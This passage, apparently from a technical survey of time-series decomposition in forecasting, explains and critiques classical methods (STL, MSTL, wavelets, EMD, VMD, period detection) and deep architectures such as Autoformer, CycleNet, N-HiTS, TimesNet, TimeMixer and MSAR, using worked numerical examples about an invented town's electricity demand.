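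An outer loop reduces the influence of outliers. It computes the remainder, gives points with larger remainders less weight, and runs the inner loop again with those weights. *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives the weight function as B(u) = (1 − u²)² for u below 1 and zero otherwise, where u is the absolute remainder divided by six times the median absolute remainder. If the median is 1 megawatt, a point 3 megawatts from the fit has a weight of 0.56, and a point 6 or more megawatts from it has zero weight. A power cut would then show up in the remainder and barely affect the trend or the daily cycle.

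The user has to supply the period and the seasonal window, which is the number of successive cycles that loess uses to smooth each subseries. R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*, the manual for a standard implementation, gives no default for the seasonal window. It recommends an odd number of at least 7, or the setting "periodic", which replaces the smoothing with a mean so every day has the same shape. The trend window defaults to 47 hours when the period is 24 hours and the seasonal window is 7. This is much shorter than a week, so the trend will follow most of any weekly cycle. The software runs the inner loop twice and omits the outer loop unless the user asks for robust fitting.

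The trend, seasonal component and remainder sum exactly to the series because the remainder is whatever the other two don't fit. In its tests on public data, however, *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* omits the remainder and adds only the trend and seasonal forecasts, so the sum leaves out any predictable pattern in the remainder.

### MSTL

STL handles only one period. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) extends it to several by running it once for each period and then repeating the whole sequence. For the invented town, the algorithm estimates the daily component and subtracts it, then estimates the weekly component from what is left and subtracts that too. In the next round, it adds the daily component back and estimates it again with the weekly one still removed, then does the same for the weekly component. The trend comes from the last run of STL. The shortest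 period comes first because a longer seasonal component could otherwise absorb the shorter cycle.

The R documentation for *mstl* describes the function as completely automated. By default, it runs two rounds and uses preset seasonal windows of 11 cycles for the shortest period, 15 for the next and so on. It takes the periods from labels attached to the series rather than discovering them, and discards any that are at least half as long as the series, since these would repeat too few times to estimate.

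This rule correctly excludes a weekly cycle from a 96-hour window. It also excludes one from a window of exactly two weeks, because 168 hours is not less than half of 336. In a 96-step window of 15-minute or 10-minute data, it excludes the daily cycle too.

The components and the remainder sum exactly to the series after the algorithm fills in any missing values. If the user requests a Box–Cox transformation, such as the logarithm, they sum to the transformed series instead.

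Bandara and colleagues tested how well MSTL recovers components they had simulated. On hourly series with fixed cycles and the least noise, its root mean squared error was 0.049 for the daily component and 0.140 for the weekly one. TBATS, a forecasting model that represents seasonality with sums of waves, did better, with 0.036 and 0.086. In another test, based on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, the researchers obtained the "true" components by applying MSTL to the real series. This gave MSTL an advantage, and it had the lowest errors for every component.

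MSTL's speed advantage is more convincing. It took 7 seconds to decompose 100 versions of the Victorian series, while the next fastest method took 612 seconds and TBATS took 2,521. Speed matters when a forecaster has to decompose a new window at every forecast date.

### Wavelets

The discrete wavelet transform splits a series by repeatedly separating averages from differences. In its simplest form, the Haar transform, it works on pairs of neighbouring values. For the series 8, 6, 1, 5, the averages of the pairs are 7 and 3, and their average is 5. This gives three components:

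| Component | Values |
|---|---|
| Overall level | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Differences between pairs | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
| Differences within pairs | 1, −1, −2, 2 |

The columns add up to the original series. Their sums of squares also add up to that of the series, 100 + 16 + 10 = 126 = 8² + 6² + 1² + 5², because the entry-by-entry products of any two columns sum to zero.

Each further level doubles the scale. With hourly data, the levels cover periods of roughly 2 to 4 hours, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32 and so on. A 24-hour wave falls mainly in the 16-to-32-hour band and a 12-hour wave mainly in the 8-to-16-hour band. A daily cycle with a sharp evening peak contains waves of both lengths and shorter ones, so it is spread over several components. The user chooses the number of levels and the wavelet, the short pattern that defines the averages and differences. Wavelets smoother than Haar separate the bands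 better but extend over more values, so the ends of the window affect more of the result.

The standard transform's output also depends on where the pairs begin. If the window moves forward by one step and the next value is 5, the series becomes 6, 1, 5, 5. The value 1 is now paired with 6 instead of 5, and its difference from the pair's mean changes from −2 to −2.5. For the first 5, that difference changes from 2 to 0, although neither value has changed. A forecaster that works through successive windows would have to learn to account for these changes. An undecimated wavelet transform avoids the problem by using every starting point, but it produces more coefficients.

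*A Decomposable Forward Process in Diffusion Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (Caldas, Kumar and Soares, 2026) relies on the parts adding up exactly to the original series. It applies the decomposition to a diffusion model, which learns to generate forecasts by reversing the gradual addition of noise. The method splits each training sample with a Fourier or wavelet transform and keeps a residual so that nothing is lost. It then adds noise to one component at a time, starting with the weakest, so that the dominant cycles survive longest. It can use other additive decompositions too, provided that the parts restore the sample exactly.

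### Finding the components in the data

#### Empirical mode decomposition

Empirical mode decomposition, which Norden Huang and colleagues introduced in 1998, doesn't require a period or a set of scales chosen in advance. It extracts the fastest oscillation first. The algorithm draws one smooth curve through the local maxima and another through the local minima, then subtracts the average of the two curves from the series. It repeats this on the result until what remains swings roughly symmetrically around zero, which gives the first component. It then subtracts that component from the series and extracts the next fastest oscillation the same way. It stops when too few peaks remain to draw the curves, and the remainder serves as the trend.

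The parts sum exactly to the original series because the algorithm obtains each one by subtraction. The user chooses when to stop refining a component and how to extend the curves beyond the first and last peaks. This extension can strongly affect the latest values of every component, which matter most to a forecaster.

In empirical mode decomposition, the number of components depends on the data, so one window may produce four and the next five, which is awkward for a network with a fixed number of inputs. A brief burst of fast oscillation can also make a single component switch between scales partway through. Ensemble empirical mode decomposition reduces this switching by adding different random noise to many copies of the series, decomposing each copy and averaging the resulting components. Some of the noise remains, so the components no longer sum exactly to the original series.

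The method also finds components in series that have no cycles. When the input is white noise, the typical period roughly doubles from each component to the next, much as it does with wavelets. A regular-looking component is therefore poor evidence of a real cycle.

#### Variational mode decomposition

Variational mode decomposition (VMD) finds all its components together, by solving an optimisation problem. The user chooses their number, K. Each component u_k has a centre frequency ω_k, and the aim is to minimise

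Σ_k ∫ (ω − ω_k)² |û_k(ω)|² dω, subject to Σ_k u_k = x,

where x is the series, û_k is the Fourier transform of u_k and the integral covers positive frequencies. Variation far from a component's centre incurs a large penalty, so each component ends up in a narrow band. The algorithm alternates between updating the components and moving each centre to the average frequency of its component, weighted by energy.

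If K is too small, a cycle without its own component can end up in the others. When K = 2 and the centres are fixed, the best solution divides each wave between the two components in inverse proportion to the squared distances from its frequency to their centres. Suppose the centres are at zero, for the trend, and at 1/24, for the daily cycle in hourly data. A weekly wave, with a frequency of 1/168, is six times as far from the daily centre as from zero, so about 97% of it goes into the trend. A 12-hour wave is twice as far from zero as from the daily centre, so a fifth of it goes into the trend. With K = 4, the trend and the daily, weekly and 12-hour waves could each have a component. But if K is too large, the algorithm may divide one cycle between several components.

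The user also sets a bandwidth penalty, which controls how narrow the bands are. The components sum exactly to the series only if the algorithm enforces the constraint and runs to convergence. With noisy data, users often turn the constraint off, which leaves a residual that they can discard or keep as an extra component. Because of these choices, Feng and colleagues needed a selection procedure for VMDNet, their forecaster based on VMD.

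### Where the periods come from

The periods most often come from the calendar. Bandara and colleagues use periods of 48 and 336 steps for the daily and weekly cycles in half-hourly Victorian electricity demand, and note that a longer record might show a yearly cycle of 17,532 steps. The documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, describes the period of 12 in a carbon dioxide series as "automatically detected", but the software takes it from the label marking the data as monthly. Calendar knowledge is reliable for electricity demand and road traffic, but it doesn't help find the cycle of a pump that switches on every 37 minutes. It also can't show whether a plausible cycle is present in the data.

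#### Autocorrelation

For n values x(t) with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a lag of k steps is

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(x(t−k) − x̄) / Σ (x(t) − x̄)².

A cycle of 24 hours produces peaks in the autocorrelation, r(k), at lags of 24, 48, 72 and so on. The analyst should remove any strong trend before looking for these peaks, because a trend makes r(k) high at all short lags. For white noise, about 95% of the values of r(k) fall within 2/√n of zero. This limit is 0.20 for 96 values and 0.08 for the town's 672.

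The highest autocorrelation peak may not be at the shortest period. The town's weekly component has a correlation with itself of 0.3 at a lag of one day and 1 at a lag of one week, while the daily component has a correlation of 1 at both lags. The highest peak is therefore at 168 hours, and using only that period would miss the simpler 24-hour pattern.

#### Peaks in the Fourier spectrum

A discrete Fourier transform expresses a window of L values as a sum of waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles in the window. The waves with the largest amplitudes suggest which periods to use, and each wave's period is L divided by its number of cycles. TimesNet, for example, folds its input according to the periods of several of the largest-amplitude waves.

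The transform can test only a fixed list of periods, and the length of the window determines which. For hourly data, the closest available frequencies to those of the daily and weekly cycles correspond to these periods:

| Window length | Nearest to 24 hours | Nearest to 168 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 24 | 96 |
| 336 | 24 | 168 |
| 512 | 24.4 | 170.7 |
| 720 | 24 | 180 |

A cycle that falls between two available frequencies spreads its energy over several of them. A daily cycle that isn't a sine wave also produces peaks in the spectrum at 12, 8 and 6 hours, so the three largest peaks may all belong to one cycle. Much of a trend's energy is at the longest periods, so a trend can look like a cycle that spans the whole window.

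The spectrum always has a largest peak, even when the series has no cycle. A window of 96 values has 47 frequencies between zero and the fastest possible oscillation. In Gaussian white noise, the largest of the 47 energy values is on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/47 = 4.4 times the mean. A forecaster that takes the largest peak will extract a period from pure noise, and usually a different one in each window.

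Combining the two methods helps because they produce different false periods. If the true period is 24 hours, the spectrum tends to add fractions of it, such as 12 and 8 hours, while the autocorrelation adds multiples, such as 48 and 72 hours. An analyst can take candidate periods from the spectrum and keep only those that coincide with a peak in the autocorrelation.

Neither autocorrelation nor the spectrum can reveal a weekly cycle in 96 hourly values. A week is 168 hours, so the autocorrelation at that lag can't be computed, and the longest period in the spectrum is 96 hours. To use the weekly cycle, a forecaster needs a longer window, a weekly profile estimated from the training data, or the day of the week as an additional input.

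### Learning the scale

All of these procedures fix their settings before the forecaster starts training. Lee and colleagues instead designed SIGMA to learn how much to smooth as part of learning to forecast. They begin by defining a family of scaling operators f(x | s), where x is a window and the scale s is a whole number. The family must satisfy two conditions:

- It is non-expansive, meaning that ‖f(x | s) − f(x′ | s)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖. Applying the operator never increases the distance between two windows.
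- It reduces energy, the sum of squared values. If one scale is a multiple of another, the output at the larger scale never has more energy, and for some windows it has less.

The restriction to multiples is necessary because a longer average can keep more of a cycle than a shorter one, as the 24-hour and 36-hour averages show. Doubling or tripling the length never increases the size of the response at any frequency. Lee and colleagues prove that moving averages, pooling, wavelet approximations and taking every s-th value all meet the definition. The definition also admits an operation that keeps only the first 1/s of the window, so meeting it does not guarantee a good summary of the slow variation.

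One argument against whole-number scales uses forecastability, which is high when a series has most of its variance at a few frequencies. The best forecastability achievable with several scales, which can be fractional and differ from one another, can't be lower than the best achievable with one whole-number scale for the whole window, because the wider choice includes every option in the narrower one. The gap between the two is provably at least C·g², where C is a positive constant for the window and g is the fastest rate at which forecastability rises when some scales increase and others decrease by the same total amount.

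Because the changes add up to zero, this bound measures the benefit of unequal scales, not of fractional ones. The evidence on fractional scales is that measured forecastability was highest at a scale between two whole numbers on all the datasets tested. But neither result is about forecast error, and smoothing can raise the forecastability of pure noise, so the argument is only weak support for expecting better forecasts.

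#### SIGMA's kernel

SIGMA smooths with a discrete version of the bell curve. The weight on a value d steps away is e^(−s) I_d(s), where I_d is a modified Bessel function and s is the variance of the curve. If s is the same at every distance, the frequency response is

H(f) = exp(−2s sin²(πf)).

The frequency response of a bell-curve weighted average is always positive and falls steadily as the frequency rises, so the trend never contains an upside-down cycle. However, the cut-off at the daily frequency is less sharp. In hourly data, a bell curve with the same variance as a 25-point moving average (52) leaves 17% of the daily wave. Reducing this to 4% requires a variance of about 94.

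SIGMA learns a separate scale s for each distance from the central value. These scales stay fixed after training, so every window from a dataset is smoothed in the same way. SIGMA passes both the smoothed series and the remainder to a small network, so no information is lost. But when the scales differ, the weights may no longer sum to 1. For example, if s is close to zero at distance zero, the central value has a weight of almost 1 and the neighbours add to it, so smoothing makes a constant series larger. The proof that the kernel is non-expansive applies only when the scales are equal.

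#### SIGMA's results

Lee and colleagues compared SIGMA with eight other multi-scale forecasters on eight datasets, using 96-step windows and averaging over the four standard horizons. SIGMA had the lowest error in 13 of the 16 long-term comparisons (MSE and MAE on each dataset), including four ties at three decimal places. The largest improvements in MSE over the next-best model were on Traffic, from 0.497 to 0.458, and Electricity, from 0.185 to 0.175. On the four ETT datasets, its lead was never more than 0.003.

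On Weather, SIGMA's MSE was 0.247, slightly worse than the best model's 0.245. Lee and colleagues suggest that fixed scales are good enough for Weather because it has few variates and is already highly forecastable. The forecastability explanation is doubtful, because Electricity has a slightly higher forecastability score than Weather (0.77 against 0.75) and SIGMA gained much more on Electricity.

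SIGMA also had the best result in 11 of 15 comparisons on M4, a collection of 100,000 shorter series recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, it trained 5.3 times as fast as AMD, a multi-scale forecaster that Lee and colleagues treat as the previous state of the art, and used about a quarter as much memory as AMD.

In the ablation on ETTh1 at 720 steps, SIGMA's MSE was 0.480, compared with 0.492 without smoothing and 0.489 with one learned scale for all distances. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the scales differ, which is also what the theorem is about. Predicting new scales for each window gave 0.490, so more flexibility did not help. An unconstrained learned filter gave 0.524, worse than no smoothing, which suggests that the kernel's shape matters as well as the network's ability to adjust it. These comparisons cover only one dataset and one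 horizon, and SIGMA's smoothing reduced MSE by about 2%.

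## How do deep networks build the decomposition in?

A forecasting network can split the look-back window, the representations inside the network, the forecast or the training loss. Most designs give each part its own branch and add up the branches' forecasts. Some designs separate a trend from a seasonal component, while others separate coarse resolutions from fine ones.

### Trend and seasonal branches

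#### Splitting again after every step

DLinear splits the window once and gives each part its own linear map. *Autoformer* also has a trend part and a seasonal part, but it repeats the split throughout the network. It has an encoder, which reads the window, and a decoder, which produces the forecast. Both work on a table X with one row per time step and one column per learned feature. The decomposition block computes

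T = AvgPool(Padding(X)), S = X − T,

where AvgPool is a moving average along the time axis and the padding fills in the missing neighbours at both ends.

The encoder keeps S after each split and discards T. The decoder starts from the second half of the window, which it splits into a trend and a seasonal part. It extends the trend over the horizon with the window's mean, and the seasonal part with zeros. Each decoder layer then processes the seasonal part in three steps, splits the result after each step, and adds the three trends to a running total:

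T(l) = T(l−1) + W₁T₁ + W₂T₂ + W₃T₃.

Here l is the layer number, and the matrices W convert learned features back into the variates of the series. The final forecast is the running total plus a projection of the remaining seasonal part. With the usual two encoder layers and one decoder layer, the moving average runs eight times: once on the window, four times in the encoder and three times in the decoder.

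The designers repeat the split because preprocessing can separate only the past. Future patterns form inside the network, so they have to be separated there. Repeating the split would achieve little without the layers in between, since subtracting a single 25-point average already removes 96% of a weekly wave from hourly data. But those layers can create new slow variation, which the next split moves into the trend. The trend branch's running total receives only smoothed quantities, so it can't represent a sharp evening peak, however long the network trains.

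#### A cycle stored outside the window

Autoformer's moving averages work only on what the network derives from its current input. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CycleNet*, instead store a cycle as part of the model. The user chooses a cycle length W, and the model keeps a table Q with W values for each variate, all initially zero. Training adjusts these values together with the rest of the network. To make a forecast, the model

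1. looks up the window's position in the cycle, repeats Q to cover the window, and subtracts it;
2. passes the deviations to a backbone, which forecasts future deviations;
3. repeats Q over the horizon and adds it to the forecast.

If c_past and c_future are the two stretches of the repeated cycle and g is the backbone, the forecast is

ŷ = g(x − c_past) + c_future.

The backbone is either a single linear layer or a two-layer network, and all variates share it. Lin and colleagues reason that long-horizon forecasting depends on stable cycles. If large networks mainly use their extra computation to extract those cycles, a model might as well store them directly.

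The stored cycle solves the earlier problem with the invented town. A 96-hour window from Monday to Thursday contains no sign that demand will fall by 14 megawatts at the weekend. With W = 168, the table can hold +4 megawatts for the weekday hours and −10 for the weekend hours. The model subtracts 4 from each value in the window, forecasts the deviations, and adds −10 to the forecasts for Saturday. It must be given the hour of the week, but it doesn't need a longer window.

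The Electricity dataset has 321 variates, so its weekly table adds 168 × 321 = 53,928 parameters. The training data cover about 110 weeks, so the model learns each entry from about 110 observations. A yearly cycle would need 8,760 entries per variate, each with only about two observations in the same data. Lin and colleagues estimate that learning a complete yearly cycle might take decades of data.

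CycleNet can also apply instance normalisation. It normalises the window before subtracting the cycle, Q, and reverses the normalisation after adding the cycle back, so Q is in units of the window's spread. If the spread doubles, the cycle's contribution to the forecast doubles. This allows daily swings to grow with demand, even though the formula adds the cycle instead of multiplying by it.

The user has to set W to the longest stable cycle in the data, and by default all variates share it. Lin and colleagues list several cases that this doesn't suit, such as electrocardiograms, where the cycle length changes with the heart rate. Because the table approximates a historical average, a few extreme values can also distort an entry and make both the cycle and the deviations wrong.

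#### A different network for each part

Most two-branch designs use the same kind of network in both branches. Zha, Wu and Xia (2026), in *DST-Net*, argue that the trend and the seasonal part need different kinds. They split the window with a moving average, forecast each part and add the forecasts.

In their Traffic data, the trends of different road sensors rise and fall together, so the trend branch compresses each sensor's window into a short vector and lets the vectors exchange information. Each sensor draws only on the K others with the highest attention scores. The seasonal part depends more on its own recent past, so the seasonal branch uses attention over time, with a penalty on distance. The penalty that it adds to the attention score between steps i and j is

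G(i, j) = −(i − j)² / (2σ²),

where σ is a learned width. Three groups of attention heads start with widths of about 0.5, 1 and 5 steps, and a fourth has no penalty. Zha and colleagues want to stop the network from matching points that have similar values but different positions in the cycle, such as a morning rise and an evening fall.

The penalty also suppresses useful matches. At σ = 5, it multiplies the weight on a step 24 hours away by e^(−11.5), or about 1/100,000. Unless training widens σ greatly, only the heads without a penalty can compare this evening with yesterday evening. To support the trend branch, Zha and colleagues give the daily rush hour as an example of a shared trend, but a 25-hour moving average would put nearly all of a daily cycle into the seasonal part.

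#### Learning the parts and keeping them distinct

Nagashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition-Based State Space Model for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, consider splitting a series with a moving average too rigid and let the network learn the split. Their model, DecompSSM, first normalises each variate's window and converts it into a vector of D numbers. The vectors for all M variates form a table X′ with M rows and D columns. Three parallel branches then turn X′ into tables H_tr, H_se and H_re, which represent the trend, seasonal component and remainder.

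Without further constraints, all three branches could learn the same thing. The training objective therefore includes two extra terms besides the forecast's MSE. The first penalises the branches if their outputs don't add up to the input:

L_rec = ‖H_tr + H_se + H_re − X′‖² / (MD).

The second penalises overlap:

L_orth = |ρ(H_tr, H_se)| + |ρ(H_tr, H_re)| + |ρ(H_se, H_re)|,

where ρ is the cosine similarity, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables divided by the product of their norms. It is zero when the tables are orthogonal.

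These penalties can't ensure that the "trend" is slow. For example, the vector (3, 5, 2) is the sum of (3, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are orthogonal to one another, so both penalties are zero. But this split doesn't separate slow variation from fast. The branches themselves have to push the components towards different speeds.

Each branch is a state-space model, which reads a sequence step by step and updates an internal state. A step-size parameter controls how much the state changes at each step. Its initial range is wide for the trend branch, intermediate for the seasonal branch and narrow for the remainder branch, and a small network then adjusts the step size to the input. But these models read from one variate to the next, not from one hour to the next. The step size therefore has no direct connection with how fast a component changes over time, so the branch names indicate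 what each branch is meant to capture more than what it does capture.

After the branches, another module averages all the variates and feeds the result back to each one, so that variates with noisy or missing values have a common reference. DecompSSM then concatenates the three tables and passes them to a single network that outputs the whole forecast. It never produces a separate trend forecast that a user could inspect, and the output network can combine the branches in ways that a sum can't represent.

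### Coarse and fine resolutions

#### Fewer numbers for slower parts

Instead of separating a trend from a cycle, Challu, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *N-HiTS*, limit how many numbers each branch can use to describe its forecast. They argue that a network with a free output for every future step is costly over long horizons and produces erratic forecasts. N-HiTS consists of a series of blocks, each of which does the following:

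1. It shortens its input by max pooling, which keeps only the largest of every k values.
2. A small neural network reads the shortened input and outputs two sets of coefficients.
3. The block interpolates between the coefficients of one set to get a forecast of all H steps. It uses the other set to construct a backcast, an approximation of its own input.
4. It subtracts the backcast from the input and passes the rest to the next block.

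The number of forecast coefficients is ⌈rH⌉, the product rH rounded up, where r is the block's expressiveness ratio. The first blocks have a small r and a large k, so they handle slow variation, and later blocks work on what is left. If x_b is the input of block b, x̃_b its backcast and ŷ_b its forecast, then

x_(b+1) = x_b − x̃_b and ŷ = ŷ_1 + ŷ_2 + … + ŷ_B.

The network learns what each backcast contains. The backcasts and the leftover from the last block add up exactly to the window, but that leftover doesn't contribute to the forecast.

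Max pooling is an unusual way to isolate slow variation because it takes the largest value in each window instead of the average. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the largest of 16 values is about 1.77 on average, so a window with more noise looks like one with a higher level. Over a 24-hour window of demand, max pooling keeps the daily peak and discards the overnight values.

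#### A 96-step forecast from three blocks

Suppose the data are hourly, the horizon is 96 steps and the three blocks have r = 1/24, 1/4 and 1. The blocks then have 4, 24 and 96 coefficients, spaced 24 hours, 4 hours and 1 hour apart. We place each coefficient in the middle of the stretch it covers, connect neighbouring coefficients with straight lines and keep the curve flat before the first coefficient and after the last. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in different patterns each block could reproduce at best.

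| Pattern over 96 hours | 4 coefficients | 24 coefficients | 96 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| 24-hour wave | at most 3% | over 99% | 100% |
| 12-hour wave | at most 1% | about 94% | 100% |
| 6-hour wave | under 1% | about 5% | 100% |
| Independent noise, on average | 4% | 25% | 100% |

For the first four days of the town's fifth week, the first block could output levels of 110.8, 111.1, 111.3 and 111.6 megawatts. These levels combine the rising trend with the 4 megawatts that the weekly cycle adds on weekdays. The block can't represent the daily cycle because its coefficients are a full day apart and joined by straight lines.

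The second block has six coefficients per day, enough to represent a smooth evening peak and a night-time trough. But if a factory added 10 megawatts between 07:00 and 08:00 each morning, this block couldn't reproduce the jump, because the narrowest bump it can produce is a triangle eight hours wide at its base. The third block has a free value for every hour, so it can add the jump.

A block that fits noise in its training targets can make errors in its forecasts as a result. A block with fewer coefficients can fit less of that noise, and the bottom row of the table shows that the first block can fit only 4% of it. Restricting the blocks also saves parameters. With 512 hidden units, as in Challu and colleagues' experiments, producing the forecast coefficients takes 512 × (4 + 24 + 96) = 63,488 weights, while three unrestricted blocks would need 147,456.

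The third block has no such restriction, so the sum of the three forecasts can take any shape. The third block could also forecast the trend and the daily cycle by itself, and only the order of the blocks and the subtraction of backcasts discourage this. In every setting that Challu and colleagues considered, the last block has one coefficient per step, so N-HiTS restricts individual branches but not the forecast as a whole.

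Challu and colleagues also prove that a network of this kind can approximate any sufficiently well-behaved forecast as closely as desired, as long as the coefficients vary smoothly with the window. The theorem allows as many coefficients as the approximation needs, so it doesn't show that a few are enough.

#### Folding the series into a table

In an hourly series with a daily cycle, demand at 18:00 on Tuesday resembles demand at 17:00 and 19:00, and also demand at 18:00 on Monday and Wednesday, which are 24 steps away in the series. *TimesNet* (2022) cuts the series into periods and places them side by side in a two-dimensional table, so that neighbouring hours and neighbouring days are both close together.

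The network takes the k largest waves in the Fourier spectrum of its representation. A wave with f cycles in N steps gets a period of

p = ⌈N / f⌉,

and the network folds the representation into a table with p rows and f columns. Each column contains one period, and each row contains the same position in successive periods. If the table has more cells than the series has steps, the network fills the extra cells with zeros.

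With 96 hours of input and a 96-hour horizon, the published code first uses a linear layer to extend the representation to N = 192 steps, so that the tables cover both past and future. A daily wave completes eight cycles in that time, which gives a table of 24 rows and 8 columns. A 3 × 3 convolution centred on Tuesday at 18:00 combines the values from 17:00 to 19:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A wave with five cycles would have a period of 39 steps, rounded up from 38.4, so its table would need three zeros as padding.

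TimesNet applies convolutions of several sizes to each table. All tables share convolution weights, so using more periods doesn't add parameters. The network then unfolds the tables and averages the results, giving more weight to those from waves of larger amplitude. It adds this average to its input. The next block repeats the procedure and may choose different periods.

Strictly speaking, TimesNet doesn't decompose the series, because each table contains all of it. The branches process the same values in different arrangements, and the network averages their outputs instead of adding up components. If the period is wrong, the convolutions combine hours that are barely related, but the series still reaches the next block unchanged.

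#### Passing information between resolutions

In N-HiTS, information travels from coarse blocks to fine ones. TimeMixer, which Shiyu Wang and colleagues published in 2024, sends it in both directions. It averages neighbouring steps to produce shorter versions of the window, for example 48, 24 and 12 steps from an original 96. At each resolution, a moving average splits the representation into a trend t_m and a seasonal part s_m, where m = 0 is the finest resolution. The seasonal parts pass information from fine to coarse,

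s_m ← s_m + B_m(s_(m−1)),

and the trends pass it from coarse to fine,

t_m ← t_m + U_m(t_(m+1)),

where B_m and U_m are small networks that also change the number of steps.

The directions differ because long cycles contain shorter ones. A weekly traffic pattern consists of seven daily patterns, so details from a fine resolution can help describe it. For the trend, the fine details are mostly noise, and the coarse version shows the overall movement more clearly.

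TimeMixer then recombines the trend and seasonal parts at each resolution and repeats the process in further blocks. After the last block, a separate predictor for each resolution outputs all H steps, and the model adds their outputs. The designers expect these predictors to complement one another, and Chen, Andre and colleagues (2025) describe them as an ensemble that makes the forecast more stable. A coarse predictor in TimeMixer can output any shape, unlike a coarse block in N-HiTS. It receives fewer input values than a finer predictor, but these already include information from finer resolutions.

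What counts as "trend" can also change with the resolution, as it does with the sampling interval. Given a long enough window, a 25-step average would put a weekly wave almost entirely into the trend at hourly resolution, but into the seasonal part when each step covers 8 hours.

Chen and colleagues object that designs like these build a hierarchy over time without a matching one over frequencies. Their model, PRISM, repeatedly halves the window into overlapping segments and splits each segment into six frequency bands, by default with a Haar wavelet transform. A small network computes a weight for each band from summary statistics such as its mean, spread and largest value. PRISM can therefore emphasise fast variation in one part of the window and slow variation in another. It needs many branches, since two rounds of halving produce four segments with six bands each, and each of the 24 combinations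 has its own forecasting network.

#### A separate forecast at every resolution

The training loss in N-HiTS and TimeMixer compares only the final, full-resolution forecast with the data, so it doesn't measure whether a coarse branch is right on its own. *MSAR* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between inputs at several scales and an output at one. It instead trains a complete forecaster for each resolution, each with its own target.

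MSAR creates a coarse series by keeping every d-th value. The coarsest forecaster F_1 reads the coarsest version of the window and predicts the future at the same spacing. Each later forecaster F_i reads a finer version X_i together with the coarser predictions:

Ŷ_i = F_i(X_i, Ŷ_coarser).

With a 96-step horizon and spacings of 4, 2 and 1, the first forecaster predicts 24 values. The second receives these values, with 24 zeros for the steps in between, and predicts 48 values. The third receives those 48 values and 48 zeros, and predicts all 96. The second and third forecasters fill the gaps and also predict again the steps that already have a value, so they can correct earlier errors.

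MSAR's training loss is the sum of the MAEs at all resolutions. In the first stage of training, each finer forecaster receives the true future values at the coarser steps. This speeds up learning, but these values aren't available when the model makes a real forecast. In the second stage, the forecasters therefore receive one another's predictions, so they learn to cope with errors from the coarser levels. Any kind of network can serve as the forecaster, so MSAR is mainly a way to extend existing models.

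Keeping only every d-th value leaves fast variation mixed in with the slow. If we take every sixth value of an hourly series, an 8-hour wave produces exactly the same samples as a 24-hour wave of the same size that peaks at the same sampled hour, so the coarse forecaster can't distinguish them. The samples are also as noisy as the original data, whereas averaging six hours would reduce the variance of independent noise to a sixth. The advantage is that every coarse prediction refers to a real measurement at a specific hour, so the finer forecasters can use it directly and training can compare it with the data.

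### Splitting the loss

A network can have separate branches and still learn from a loss that treats the forecast as a whole. In *DBLoss*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on MSE sometimes fail to capture the trend or the seasonal pattern within the horizon, even when they have decomposition modules. They split both the forecast and the true future values into trend and seasonal parts, compute a separate loss for each part, and add the two losses with chosen weights. The loss works with any deep forecasting model and requires no change to the model itself.

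The split uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent values more weight. In the form that Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, give for exponential smoothing, each new smoothed value is

α × (latest observation) + (1 − α) × (previous smoothed value),

where α is between 0 and 1. A small α gives a smoother trend. This average uses only the current and earlier steps, so it needs no padding at the end of the horizon.

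Splitting the loss can penalize a persistent error more than a fluctuating one of the same size, even when the trend and seasonal parts have equal weight. Suppose that both parts use squared error with a weight of 1, and that α = 0.2. One forecast is always 1 megawatt too high, and another alternates between 1 megawatt too high and 1 too low. Ordinary MSE is 1 for both. With the split loss, the constant error falls entirely in the trend, so its loss is still 1. Once the average has settled, the alternating error leaves ±0.11 in the trend and ±0.89 in the seasonal part, so its loss is 0.11² + 0.89² = 0.80.

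The total forecast becomes less accurate because the split loss squares the errors in the two components separately and omits the cross term, which accounts for whether those errors cancel or add up. The loss therefore doesn't reward cancellation and can favour forecasts with accurate components over forecasts with the lowest total error. That might be worthwhile for a user who cares about the trend itself, but an MSE benchmark measures total error.

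### What the designs add to a network

The designs differ in whether they strictly limit what a branch can express, and in whether the model can give different forecasts for two identical windows from different points in the weekly cycle. A model can do that only if it uses information from outside the window. The answers in the table are for networks with no calendar inputs, such as the day of the week, apart from the cycle position that CycleNet needs.

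| Design | Limit on a branch | Different forecasts for identical windows? |
|---|---|---|
| CycleNet | The cycle has W values per variate and never changes shape | Yes, if their positions in the cycle differ |
| N-HiTS | Coarse blocks have few coefficients | No |
| Autoformer | The trend receives only smoothed quantities | No |
| MSAR | Coarse forecasters predict only some of the steps | No |
| TimesNet | Each convolution combines only nearby cells of a table | Only through the choice of periods |
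| TimeMixer | Coarse predictors read few values but can output any shape | No |
| DST-Net | Most seasonal attention heads favour nearby steps | No |
| DecompSSM | None, but a penalty discourages overlap | No |

The limits in CycleNet and N-HiTS are the easiest to interpret. CycleNet's weekly table repeats every week, so it can't reproduce noise that occurred only last Tuesday. In N-HiTS, four coefficients are too few to represent a daily cycle. In both designs, another branch can represent what the limited branch can't, so the limits influence how the network divides the forecast among its branches without ruling out any forecast. DecompSSM's penalties are weaker because training can trade them off against forecast accuracy.

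CycleNet is the only design in the table whose decomposition systematically adds information. All the networks learn their weights from the training data, but without calendar inputs the others can't reliably distinguish a 96-hour window that ends on a Thursday from an identical one that ends on a Saturday. The published versions of Autoformer and TimesNet do receive the hour and the day of the week, which removes this disadvantage without a decomposition. Even without those inputs, TimesNet is a partial exception because its published code averages the amplitudes over all the windows in a batch before choosing the periods, so a window's forecast can depend on the other windows in its batch.

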